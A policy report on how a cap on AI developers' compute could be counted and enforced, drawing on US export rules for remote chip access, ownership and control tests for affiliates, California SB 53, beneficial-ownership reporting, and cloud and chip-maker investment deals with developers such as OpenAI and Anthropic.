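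If the data center can't or won't provide the information, the supplier has to treat this as a red flag and resolve it before shipping. Katten goes further and says the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use. Either way, a data center that keeps its customers secret might get no more chips. A similar provision would be useful in a compute cap, because a cloud provider that refused to identify its customers to the regulator would lose its supply of chips, and the regulator wouldn't have to prove that any particular customer was a front for a developer that had reached its limit.

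A false answer is harder to deal with than no answer. A front company can give the data center a genuine certificate of incorporation and a list of plausible owners. The data center passes these to the supplier, which never meets the customer and has no obvious reason to doubt them. Because the presumption penalizes a failure to answer, it gives dishonest customers a reason to prepare better documents.

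The rule also covers changes after delivery. Suppose an operator in Thailand buys 3,000 H100s to serve Thai banks and two years later rents 800 of them to a Chinese developer. The chips haven't moved, but under export law a change in their use within a foreign country can count as a transfer, and the operator needs a license. This holds even if the operator bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. A supplier that ships chips without a license must warn the recipient about this requirement. The usual exemption for foreign-made products with only a small share of American parts doesn't apply, so chips built into a foreign server are still covered.

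A cap would need something similar, because a developer's total compute can change without anyone buying or selling chips. The rule is weak here because BIS has few ways to notice a change of customer in Thailand. The supplier checks before it ships, and after that the duty falls mostly on the operator.

Data centers that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a license. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the rule leaves open which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days. Data centers that don't get a license in time may "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster. BIS can't easily shut down a foreign data center, so its main threat is to cut off future chips. That threat matters more to an operator that plans to expand than to one that already has all the chips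 it wants.

### The older control and the 50 percent test

BIS says that some of these rentals already needed a license before the new rule. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a restricted country, even if the company operates elsewhere. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to another section of the regulations. When BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule, companies asked whether the older requirement still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026). On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that it did, including for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026).

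That guidance settled who could receive chips, but not who could rent them. The 2023 rule covered chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, and most people in the industry took this to mean an entity that would get the chips. BIS now reads it to include chips sent to a data center in a third country to supply compute to a Chinese company. On this reading, the older control applies when a restricted company uses more than 50 percent of a data center's compute. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) objects that this makes the ban on such rentals retroactive to 2023, although the rule never expressly mentioned renting. If BIS is right, Indosat's deal with INF Tech may have needed a license after all, depending on how much of the data center INF Tech used.

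Nvidia uses a similar test for its own sales, reportedly refusing to sell to customers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms.

A test based on a share of the compute treats small data centers more strictly than large ones. A Chinese company reaches the limit at 500 chips in a data center with 1,000 H100s, but it could rent 49,000 in one with 100,000 and stay under the limit. The 12 million TPP trigger, equal to about 758 H100s, is stricter than the share test in any data center with more than about 1,515 H100s. In the data center with 100,000, it applies at less than 1 percent of the chips.

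A percentage test would be nearly useless for a cap because a developer could lower its share by renting in a bigger building. Nvidia's policy has the same flaw, because a cloud company could rent 40,000 chips to a Chinese developer and still comply by renting another 41,000 to customers from other countries.

| Rule | What it adds up | Toward whom | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, small orders | Chips delivered in a year | The company that takes delivery | 26.9 million TPP |
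| AI Diffusion Rule, location limits | Chips owned | A company with its subsidiaries and parents | 25% outside the allied group, 7% in any one country there |
| 2023 control, as BIS now reads it | Share of a data center's compute | A restricted company | More than 50% |
| Remote access rule | Access at one data center or linked ones | Restricted companies, probably together | More than 12 million TPP |
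| Nvidia's reported sales policy | Share of a cloud company's chips | Chinese firms together | More than 50% |

### The dispute over legal authority

BIS may not have the legal power to restrict compute rentals. It advised in January 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that supplying computing capacity falls outside the export rules, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Wiley concludes that before November 2026, export controls didn't stop data centers from renting to customers in restricted countries. This contradicts BIS's new account of the 2023 control, and Morrison Foerster also calls the agency's claims about past rentals "contestable".

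BIS calls the new rule "a logical extension of existing controls", The Vanguard USA reports. That description fits the supplier's duty best, because BIS has long required licenses for goods based on what the buyer will do with them, and a chip that leaves the United States is plainly an export, whoever uses it. It fits less well when an operator takes on a Chinese customer years after the chips arrived, because the only new thing the operator provides is a service. WilmerHale treats this part of the rule as an apparent expansion of the agency's power.

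BIS's own conduct supports the doubters. It had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export-control law to remote access, and WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed the new power. The House passed the bill by 369 to 22 in January 2026, but at last report the Senate had not. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

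BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement between agencies. The rule is an interim final rule, so it took effect before BIS considered public comments. Companies can comment until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be key issues.

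A cap on American developers would probably need an act of Congress, whatever happens to this rule. Export law governs goods and technology that go to foreign countries or foreign people, so it gives BIS no obvious power over how many chips OpenAI rents in Texas.

### Rentals at unlinked sites

The remote access rule would make a poor cap if Congress applied it unchanged to domestic developers, because it limits what a data center supplies, not what a company holds. Neither Katten nor Morrison Foerster describes BIS adding up what one company rents at unlinked sites, and the duties fall on suppliers and operators, who could not calculate that total.

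Suppose a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s at each of 30 unlinked sites. Each site supplies about 11.1 million TPP, which is below the licensing threshold if the site has no other restricted customers. The developer has 21,000 H100s in total, almost 28 times the threshold, and nobody has needed a license. A developer could avoid a reporting threshold in the same way by splitting its rentals among cloud providers instead of sites.

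The low reporting threshold limits how many chips a developer could hide by splitting them across unlinked sites. If a cap of 500,000 H100e used the same threshold of 757 chips per site, a developer would need at least 34 unlinked sites to hide 25,000 chips, or 5 percent of its limit. Finding 34 operators and keeping their sites separate is a lot of work for that much extra compute. But export controls were designed to keep large clusters out of certain countries, and for that purpose 30 separate groups of 700 chips are much less worrying than one group of 21,000. The separate groups would be nearly as worrying as the single one under a cap meant to slow automated AI research, because the small experiments can run on separate clusters. The cap would therefore have to count all of a developer's chips, whether or not the sites were linked.

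The rule also requires a license to ship certain advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. Exporters using this exclusion must report each transaction to BIS by the first business day of the next month. According to National Law Review, the reports must name the parties and their ultimate parents, and give the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS could use them to calculate how much capacity each American parent company had received in those five countries. If exporters and domestic sellers had to file the same report for every country, a regulator would have a running total of the chips delivered to each corporate group, but it would still need reports from cloud providers to find out who was using them.

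### Data centers inside the United States

The rule applies to exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, and its text refers to "overseas data centers". Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes it as a control on operators of data centers outside the United States. Since a sale to a data center in Texas isn't an export, the rule doesn't seem to restrict what that data center rents to a Chinese company. If so, a Chinese developer that needs a license to use 758 H100s in Malaysia could rent them in Texas without one.

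A domestic cap couldn't make the same exception for chips in the United States. Many of the chips that leading American developers use are there, including those OpenAI uses at Abilene and Anthropic uses at Colossus 1, so a rule that covered only foreign sites would leave out most of the capacity a cap is meant to limit. The cap would have to count both domestic and foreign chips, as the Diffusion Rule's location limits did when they compared a company's foreign chips with its total.

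### The exclusion for recommender systems

The license requirement doesn't apply to compute that a restricted company uses only for a commercial recommender system, such as software that suggests products in an online shop or videos on a social network. The operator or supplier must file a notice with BIS to use the exclusion. The exclusion protects ordinary business, such as a Chinese shopping app that needs computers near its customers in Brazil.

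Most of this depends on the word "only", and compliance is hard to check because a cloud provider can't normally see its customer's code. The provider might notice if steady traffic from shoppers gave way to thousands of chips working together on one job. It would be less likely to notice a customer using the chips for recommendations by day and small experiments at night.

Under a cap, the same exclusion would exempt far more compute, including the roughly 0.8 million H100e that run Meta's advertising and recommendation systems. If lawmakers wanted to spare such businesses, a higher limit would be safer than an exemption because the chips would still be counted.

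### Spin-offs

A company can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary, but the subsidiary may fall outside the rule if the company spins it off. Suppose a Chinese company owns an AI lab headquartered in Singapore. The rule covers the lab because its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. If the company gives the lab's shares to its own shareholders, the lab no longer has a parent. As the trigger is usually described, the lab is then no longer restricted, even if nearly all of its shareholders live in China.

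Jones Day describes the trigger more broadly, as covering companies that people or entities in a restricted country own or control. That version would cover the spun-off lab if its Chinese shareholders together had control. The required customer checks also cover direct and indirect ownership, which is broader than the location of the ultimate parent. A data center could therefore discover that Chinese investors own 60 percent of the lab and still be unsure whether it needs a license. The answer is simpler if the lab keeps training models for its former parent, because the compute is then "for" a restricted company.

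American developers could do the same under a cap that applied to each ultimate parent. A developer that had reached a cap of 500,000 H100e could move its automated research team into a new company and distribute that company's shares to its existing shareholders. Neither company would own the other, so each would be its own ultimate parent. The new company could then acquire another 500,000 H100e, even though both companies would have the same owners on the day of the split.

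## Subsidiaries, parents and beneficial owners

A developer might set up another company to escape a cap on compute. Laws on export controls, sanctions and money laundering have to deal with similar evasion, and they use three terms for the ties between companies and their owners. An *affiliate* is a company tied to another by ownership or control, as its parent, its subsidiary, or a sister company with the same parent. The *ultimate parent* is the company at the top of the chain. Google DeepMind's ultimate parent is Alphabet, so a cap on ultimate parents would count all of Google's roughly 5 million H100e, not just the 1.6 million or so that DeepMind uses. A *beneficial owner* is the individual who ultimately owns or controls a company.

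A law also has to say how close the tie between an owner and a company must be. Some laws set a percentage of ownership, which anyone with an accurate list of shareholders can check. Others require a judgment about control. The US rules on foreign investment use both methods. In the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), *§ 800.208 Control* defines control as a power, "whether or not exercised", that an investor can get from a majority of the votes or just a "dominant minority". The threshold in *§ 800.244 Substantial interest* is 25 percent of the votes for a foreign buyer of an American business.

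### A percentage test: the Affiliates Rule

Until September 2025, a company on the US Entity List could get around its listing by setting up a subsidiary. Exporters needed a license to sell to the listed company, but usually not to a legally distinct subsidiary. BIS could list the subsidiary when it found out, but the owner could then set up another. Tewarie (2025), in *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications*, calls this a long-standing gap.

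The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), which lawyers call the Affiliates Rule, extends the restrictions on listed parties to any foreign company in which they own 50 percent or more, directly, indirectly or in aggregate. If one listed company owns 30 percent of a chip buyer and another owns 20 percent, the buyer is restricted, even if the two owners have never cooperated. If the owners face different restrictions, the buyer is subject to the strictest ones, even if those are the smaller shareholder's.

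A cap couldn't use the aggregation rule unchanged. Several listed owners can together pass their restrictions on to a company, because it is either restricted or not. Under a cap, the regulator also has to decide which developer's total the company's chips count toward. If two rival developers own 30 and 20 percent of a cloud company, adding the stakes shows only that capped developers own half of it. Aggregation works better for stakes within one group. If a developer holds 30 percent through one subsidiary and 20 percent through another, it owns half the cloud company, and the chips should count toward its total.

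### Tracing ownership through a chain

BIS modeled its test on the 50 percent rule of the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that runs US sanctions. Under that rule, if sanctioned people together own at least half of a company, directly or indirectly, the company's property is frozen too, whether or not OFAC has named it. One version of the rule is in the Venezuela sanctions regulations on eCFR.

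Both rules trace ownership one link at a time, without multiplying the stakes along the chain. In BIS's example, two listed companies own 35 percent and 15 percent of Company C. Because their stakes add up to 50 percent, C is restricted and its holdings count as if it were listed itself. C owns 50 percent of Company D, so D is restricted too, although the listed companies' combined economic share of D is only $0.5 \times 0.5 = 25$ percent. The chain can be any length. After five links of 50 percent each, the last company is still restricted, although the economic share is about 3 percent.

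The method depends heavily on what happens at each link. Suppose a listed company owns 50 percent of X and 10 percent of Y, and X owns another 40 percent of Y. X is restricted, so its stake counts in full:

$$10\% + 40\% = 50\%$$

Suppose a listed company owns 50 percent of X and 10 percent of Y, and X owns 40 percent of Y. X is restricted, so its shares in Y are added to the listed company's own. The count for Y is then 50 percent, and Y is restricted too. If the listed company sells a tenth of its stake in X and keeps 45 percent, X is no longer restricted, its shares in Y are no longer counted, and the count for Y falls to 10 percent. If stakes were instead multiplied along the ownership chain, the same sale would lower the listed company's share of Y only from 30 percent to 28.

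The European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation, due to apply from July 2027, finds the people who own a company through a chain by multiplying the stakes at each link. It sets a threshold of 25 percent and has a separate test for control. Multiplication is less sensitive to small share sales, but on its own it fits a compute cap badly. If a developer owns just over half of a company that owns just over half of another, it can usually decide what both companies do with their chips, although its economic share of the second is little more than a quarter.

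### What the percentage leaves out

The Affiliates Rule is based on ownership, so a firm isn't restricted just because a company on a restricted-party list picks most of its directors and owns 40 percent of its shares. BIS treats a large minority stake or shared directors only as a red flag for diversion. It asked for public comments on whether the 50 percent ownership threshold is too high.

The rule also leaves out American companies, even those that listed companies wholly own, as National Law Review explains. These American companies remain responsible for their own exports. In August 2026, Senators Husted and Warner introduced the ADVERSARIES Act, which would have BIS review whether American affiliates of listed companies can get products that their foreign parents can't, The Siasat Daily reported. A cap with the same omission would be nearly useless, because a developer could avoid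 it by setting up a second company in Delaware.

BIS allows exceptions to its 50 percent rule. The government committee that manages the Entity List can add a company whose listed owner holds less than 50 percent if it has specific evidence of a risk to national security or foreign policy. It can also exempt an affiliate above 50 percent that poses no significant risk of diverting goods to its listed owner. A cap could work the same way, with a percentage that settles most cases and a regulator that can override it in either direction if it gives reasons. BIS expected its Entity List changes to create a modest amount of extra work, about 170 more license applications and 30 exclusion requests a year.

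Nobody has been able to check that estimate, because the rule operated for only six weeks. It took effect on September 29, 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it on November 10 in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025), as part of a trade deal in which China suspended its own controls on rare earth minerals. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) moved the date to January 10, 2027, when the US-China trade truce also expires. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that the text is unchanged and that the rule will return unless BIS acts again. OFAC's version has stayed in force.

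National Law Review predicts that the rule will remain a negotiating tool. An attribution rule for compute could become one too, especially if a cap were part of an agreement between governments. If the attribution rule were an agency regulation, a president could suspend it to settle a trade dispute while leaving the cap in force. The cap would then limit each company but not the group.

### Control in SB 53

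*California SB 53* (2025), a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, defines an affiliate as a person (which can legally be a company) "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or through intermediaries. "Common control" covers sister companies, even if they have no parent company. If one founder holds 60 percent of the votes in two developers, they are affiliates under the California law. The trigger in the US remote access rule, which Morrison Foerster describes in terms of an "ultimate parent company", might not cover these two developers.

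Under SB 53, a "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A frontier developer with $50 million in revenue is therefore large if its parent had $600 million. A developer qualifies as a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. That definition, reprinted by Counsel Stack, refers to the computing power that "the person" has used or intends to use, and doesn't mention affiliates.

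A corporate group might exploit that difference together with a loophole in how laws count training compute. In distillation, a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, found that neither Executive Order 14110 nor the EU AI Act made clear whether the existing model's compute counts if that model was itself below the threshold. Distillation can reduce the compute needed by up to about ten times, so they recommend that regulators account for this reduction when they apply the threshold.

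Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations, and a sister company distills it into a second model using another $3 \times 10^{25}$. On a literal reading of SB 53, neither company is a frontier developer, so the group's revenue never matters. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that a developer applies to an earlier model, but a distilled model is a new model. A cap on chips would avoid this problem, but it would still have to apply the affiliate definition to the chips.

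SB 53's list of definitions doesn't include control. A 51 percent shareholder plainly has it. A founder with 35 percent of the votes may have it too if the other shareholders are scattered and seldom vote, but a court would have to decide if the founder denied it. Developers need to know which companies count as their affiliates before they order chips, so a cap that relied on control would need a regulator that could rule on this in advance.

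### What happened to ownership reporting

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to stop criminals from hiding behind anonymous companies. Small companies would have to tell the Treasury's FinCEN office who their beneficial owners were, meaning anyone who "exercises substantial control" over the company or who owns or controls at least 25 percent of it (quoted in Dorsey & Whitney, 2022). If five founders own 20 percent each, none reaches the ownership threshold, but those who make the company's major decisions still count because they exercise substantial control.

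Such reports would have helped to enforce a cap. They list people, not parent companies, so they wouldn't be enough to calculate a group's total compute. But suppose the regulator suspects that Northlake, the cloud customer with 9,000 rented chips, is a front. If Northlake's report lists a senior executive of a developer at its limit, the regulator has a reason to investigate.

Few companies have to file the reports now. The original deadline was January 1, 2025, and courts blocked and revived it several times around that date. In March 2025 the Treasury said it would not enforce penalties against American companies, then exempted them in an interim rule. *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2026) announced that the exemption was permanent, and *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and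 US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues) gives August 14, 2026 as the date it took effect. Only foreign companies that register to do business in the United States still have to report, and they don't have to name American owners.

Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on October 27 to challenge FinCEN's exemptions from the Corporate Transparency Act. They say the exemptions cut the number of reporting companies from more than 32 million to fewer than 30,000 (Land Line, *BOI reporting*, 2026) and that a foreign company can avoid the remaining reporting duty by creating an American subsidiary. FinCEN plans to delete exempt companies' existing reports by February 2027, and the states want the court to stop that too (National Law Review, *States Challenge FinCEN's Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions*, 2026).

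Congress has not repealed the Corporate Transparency Act. A federal appeals court upheld it in December 2025, and the Supreme Court had not yet decided whether to hear the case when National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update* appeared. In its brief to the Supreme Court, the government acknowledged that a future administration could restore the reporting duty. If FinCEN has deleted the data by then, companies would have to file again.

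Tewarie concludes that exporters can't comply with the Affiliates Rule unless they learn who owns their foreign customers, up to the ultimate beneficial owner. But the US government has stopped collecting the same information about American companies, and most of the developers that a cap would limit are American. Cloud providers would have to identify a front company's owners themselves, without a federal database to check the answers against.

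Britain and EU countries still have registers. Since 2016, Companies House has published British companies' "people with significant control". These include anyone with more than 25 percent of the shares or votes, anyone who can appoint most of the board, and anyone with significant influence by other means, so the definition resembles the two-part American one. The public lost its general right to search the EU registers in 2022, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this access violated privacy rights. Authorities still have access, as do journalists and others who can show a legitimate interest.

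The registers rely on what companies report about themselves. For years Companies House published filings without checking them. A 2023 law gave it power to question and reject false information, and in November 2025 it began to require directors and controlling owners to verify their identities. This makes it harder to register an invented person, but a real person can still pose as the owner on a developer's behalf. An entry showing no link to a developer would therefore be only weak evidence that Northlake was independent.

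### Trying the tests on hard cases

Suppose Northlake has grown to 200,000 H100e, and a developer at its cap of 500,000 buys 49 percent of the shares and the right to appoint four of the seven directors. Under the 50 percent test, Northlake's chips don't count toward the developer's total, although the developer can decide what they compute. Under the foreign-investment definition of control, the total rises to 700,000 as soon as the developer has the power to direct Northlake, even if it hasn't used that power. This favors the control test, because the developer could use the power at short notice. If the developer instead took three seats and relied on a friendly fourth director, the chips still wouldn't count under a percentage test, and they would count under a control test only if the regulator learned about the friendship.

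A spin-off that leaves two companies with the same shareholders is harder for both tests, even if the developer signs a contract to buy the new company's research. A control test might find common control if one founder had a majority of the votes in both companies, but if each has thousands of small shareholders, probably nobody controls either one. A test based on common shareholders would also weaken as shares change hands and the overlap shrinks.

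The supply contract is a better guide. If the new company has 200,000 H100e and uses 150,000 to run experiments for its former parent, those 150,000 should count toward the parent and the other 50,000 toward the new company. The regulator could also presume that the two remain affiliates for a few years after the split, unless they show that they have separate managers and don't share research. This presumption should apply only to companies that used to be a single company, because an ordinary supplier may depend on one customer without being under its control.

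When the parent is a nonprofit, the percentage test may have nothing to measure, because nonprofits have no shareholders. The chain of ownership ends with the organization, so a search for beneficial owners has to look at who runs it. Similarly, under the rule that makes banks identify their customers' owners, if a trust holds at least 25 percent of a company, the beneficial owner is the trustee, according to eCFR.

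A nonprofit can also control a developer through a minority stake. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new company and kept the power to appoint its directors. The 50 percent test would not treat the foundation as the parent, but a control test would. The choice of test makes little difference while a nonprofit controls only one developer. If it controlled two, or if two nonprofits with the same board each controlled one, both developers' chips should count toward one total.

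A government can own shares in several rival developers. MGX, an investment fund backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, has invested in both OpenAI and xAI, though neither stake is close to 50 percent. If a state owned 60 percent of each of three developers, the percentage test would make all of them affiliates. If each had 200,000 H100e, their combined 600,000 would exceed a cap of 500,000, although each alone would be well below it. The developers could fairly object that they compete with each other and share nothing. EU merger law generally treats state-owned companies as separate if they make their commercial decisions independently.

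That exception would be risky under a cap. A government that wanted to win a race to superintelligence could, within days, order the three developers to pool their chips. A definition of control that includes unused power would count them together from the start. If the cap is a treaty between governments, this question may not matter much, since a national limit would cover all three developers. Under a domestic cap, lawmakers would have to choose, and counting the three together is safer if the state can replace their managers.

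How a 50-50 joint venture's compute is counted depends on the wording of the ownership threshold. The Affiliates Rule covers ownership of "50 percent or more". Under that threshold, the venture's 200,000 H100e would count in full toward both parents, for a combined count of 400,000. If the law said "more than 50 percent", they would count toward neither. A test based on control would be no clearer, because each parent can block the other's decisions but can't make any alone.

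### In full or in proportion to the stake

The joint venture would be simple if each parent counted half the chips. More generally, a developer's total under any of these rules is

$$T = c_0 + \sum_i w_i c_i$$

where $c_0$ is the number of chips it holds itself, $c_i$ is the number held by another company $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight that the law gives to the tie between them. Under full counting, $w_i$ is 1 if the tie passes the test and 0 if it doesn't. Under proportional counting, $w_i$ is the developer's percentage stake. The table applies both to the hard cases, assuming that each company other than the parent has 200,000 H100e.

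| Case | Full, 50% ownership test | Full, control test | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% stake and a board majority | 0 | 200,000 | 98,000 |
| Spin-off with a supply contract | 0 | Probably 0 | 0 |
| Nonprofit with 26% that appoints the board | 0 | 200,000 | 52,000 |
| State with 60% of three developers | 600,000 | 600,000, unless independence is a defense | 360,000 |
| 50-50 joint venture | 200,000 for each parent | Disputed | 100,000 for each parent |

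Proportional counting has two advantages. If it includes every owner, the shares add up to the real number of chips. It also removes the cliff at 50 percent, where selling one share can take 200,000 chips out of a developer's total. Without that cliff, a developer gains less by staying just below a threshold. Suppose it buys 49 percent of five companies, each with its own allowance of 500,000 H100e. Under full counting with a 50 percent test, none of their chips join its total. Under proportional counting, it has to add

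$$5 \times 0.49 \times 500{,}000 = 1{,}225{,}000$$

and it is far over the limit.

A controlling shareholder can usually direct all of a company's chips, but proportional counting attributes only its ownership share to it. A developer can therefore lower its count by adding companies to the chain of ownership. If it owns 51 percent of a company that owns 51 percent of another, which owns 51 percent of a third, its share of the third is $0.51^3$, or about 13 percent. If the third company had 500,000 H100e, the developer would count only about 66,000 of them, even if it could appoint every director along the chain.

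The method also assigns chips to investors who have no say in their use. Based on Epoch AI's ownership estimates, a fund that held 8 percent of both Google and Meta at the end of 2025 would have been assigned about 580,000 H100e, exceeding a cap of 500,000 even if it ran no AI models.

It makes more sense to use both methods. A company that controls another should count all of that company's chips, and the same rule should apply at each level of ownership. A developer with a large stake but no control should count a share equal to its stake, which would deal with the five 49 percent companies. Passive funds that develop no AI should count nothing. The law would then need a minimum stake below which a developer counts nothing. Thresholds in existing laws range from 25 percent for beneficial owners down to 10 percent in limits on futures positions.

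Those numbers come from other fields, and nobody has tested them against what a shareholder can get an AI company to do. Pistillo and Villalobos had better evidence for their floor on fine-tuning. They recommend that regulators count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, because they found a statistically significant performance gain of about 2 percent when fine-tuning used 14.4 percent. A floor based on shares would also miss much of the influence of minority investors that supply a developer's compute, since that influence can come from the supply contract.

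For a 50-50 joint venture with 200,000 chips, the agreement between the parents should decide the count. If it reserves 100,000 chips for each parent, each should count 100,000. If either parent can use all 200,000 when the other isn't using them, each should count all 200,000, because it has that many available in some hours. The parents could lower their counts by writing a fixed split into the contract and enforcing it in their job-scheduling software. An auditor could then check the split in the software's logs.

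## Investors' clusters and compute-for-equity deals

In October 2025 Microsoft owned roughly 27 percent of OpenAI and had just won a contract to sell it another $250 billion of cloud services. The stake would not count under a 50 percent ownership test, and a use test would count only the chips OpenAI was already renting. Neither test shows whether the stake and the contract together give OpenAI a claim on the rest of Microsoft's chips, or give Microsoft influence over OpenAI's. The same problem arises with Anthropic, because Amazon and Google have both invested in it and rent chips to it.

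### Cash that returns as cloud bills

In a compute-for-equity deal, a supplier of chips or cloud services provides compute to an AI developer and either takes a stake in the developer or gives the developer a stake in itself. Usually, a cloud company invests cash in a developer, which promises to spend much of the money on that company's cloud. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff report, calls this "circular spending". The staff used the agency's legal powers to get internal documents about three such partnerships.

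According to press reports collected by the FTC staff, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon, not counting any commitment attached to Amazon's latest $4 billion. Google had invested $2.55 billion, and Anthropic had promised to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. At least one cloud company said publicly that separate teams had negotiated the investment and the cloud contract, but the staff found documents suggesting that several of the companies saw the two deals as linked.

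These investments could pay for a lot of compute. If an H100e rents for $2 an hour, it costs $17,520 a year, so $10 billion would rent

$$\frac{10{,}000{,}000{,}000}{17{,}520} \approx 571{,}000 \text{ H100e}$$

for a year, more than a cap of 500,000 would allow. Google committed $10 billion in cash to Anthropic in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Another $30 billion will follow if Anthropic meets performance targets, and Anthropic said Google would also support a large expansion of its computing capacity. The money itself shouldn't count as compute, since a developer can spend it on salaries, and a developer at its cap couldn't lawfully spend it on more chips. The harder question is about the chips the investor already has.

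Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and later raised the total to more than $13 billion. For several years OpenAI had to buy all its computing from Microsoft. *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), from a review by the UK's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, describes how the terms changed in January 2025. Microsoft kept a right of first refusal on new capacity, so OpenAI could buy elsewhere only what Microsoft didn't supply.

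In October, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had given up this right, and valued its stake at about $135 billion. Under terms Microsoft (2026) announced the following April, it remains OpenAI's "primary cloud partner", but OpenAI can serve its products from any company's cloud. Microsoft described itself as a "major shareholder" without giving a percentage, and new investors may have diluted its 27 percent stake.

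Amazon, one of the new investors, agreed in February 2026 to put up to $50 billion into OpenAI, and OpenAI expanded an existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud, Index.vn reports. Amazon therefore backs two competing developers and rents chips to both.

### Chip makers' deals

Chip makers tie their deals to hardware purchases. Nvidia joined OpenAI's funding round in October 2024. In September 2025 the two companies signed a nonbinding letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia later settled on a smaller investment.

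In October 2025, AMD, Nvidia's main rival in data center GPUs, gave OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, about a tenth of the company. The right takes effect in stages as OpenAI installs AMD chips, from the first gigawatt up to six, and as AMD's share price reaches set targets. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to power at the end of 2025, six gigawatts would be about 5.5 million H100e, though the real figure would probably be higher because newer chips do more computation per watt.

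AMD's deal with OpenAI could help a regulator check OpenAI's chip count. Under a cap, OpenAI would gain by understating its chips, but to collect its AMD shares it has to show AMD how many it has installed. AMD has its own reason to check for overstatement, because it would lose money by giving away shares OpenAI had not earned. The milestones would not cover chips from other makers, but an auditor could compare AMD's figure with those from a cloud company, which might want to please OpenAI as a customer.

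| Supplier and developer | Supplier's investment | Developer's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | More than $13 billion, for a stake of about 27% in October 2025 | $250 billion of additional cloud services |
| Amazon and OpenAI | Up to $50 billion, agreed in February 2026 | A $38 billion cloud contract, since expanded |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion by November 2024 | At least $4 billion of cloud spending, and an expansion of several gigawatts agreed in April 2026 |
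| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion by late 2023, then $10 billion in April 2026 and up to $30 billion more | At least $3 billion of cloud spending, and an expansion of several gigawatts agreed in April 2026 |
| Nvidia and OpenAI | Up to $100 billion planned in 2025, later reduced | At least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, under the original plan |
| AMD and OpenAI | A warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares | Up to 6 gigawatts of AMD chips |

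### Two directions of counting

At the end of 2025, Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana had Trainium chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, and Epoch AI says it houses much of Anthropic's compute. Under a use test, whatever Anthropic has reserved there already counts toward Anthropic. It remains open whether the rest of Amazon's chips should count toward Anthropic, and whether Anthropic's chips should count toward Amazon.

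If an investor's whole cluster counted toward the developer, Google's roughly 5 million H100e alone would put Anthropic far over any plausible cap because of machines it had no right to use. If the developer's compute counted toward the investor instead, Google's total would rise by at most Anthropic's 1.19 million H100e, and by less if Google's total already included the chips it rented to Anthropic.

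An investor's chips matter to a developer's total if the developer could get them at short notice. Whether the developer's chips matter to the investor's total depends on whether the investor could direct their use. Nvidia and AMD sell most of their chips and don't keep large clusters, so short-notice access mainly matters for investors that are cloud companies.

### Would the investor's chips be available when it mattered?

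The case for counting the investor's cluster toward the developer runs like this:

1. The investor has many more chips than the developer rents, and can free some of them quickly.
2. Its stake gives it a reason to prefer this developer to other customers.
3. It will therefore supply extra chips when they matter most, for example in the first weeks of automated AI research.
4. The developer can put those chips to work at once.
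5. A cap should limit what a developer could do at short notice, so the chips should count now.

Large cloud companies own many chips but have few to spare. Microsoft told investors in July 2024 that it was "constrained on AI capacity", and Amazon said much the same that October. An investor that wanted to free more than its idle and interruptible chips would have to break contracts with other customers or take chips from its own researchers.

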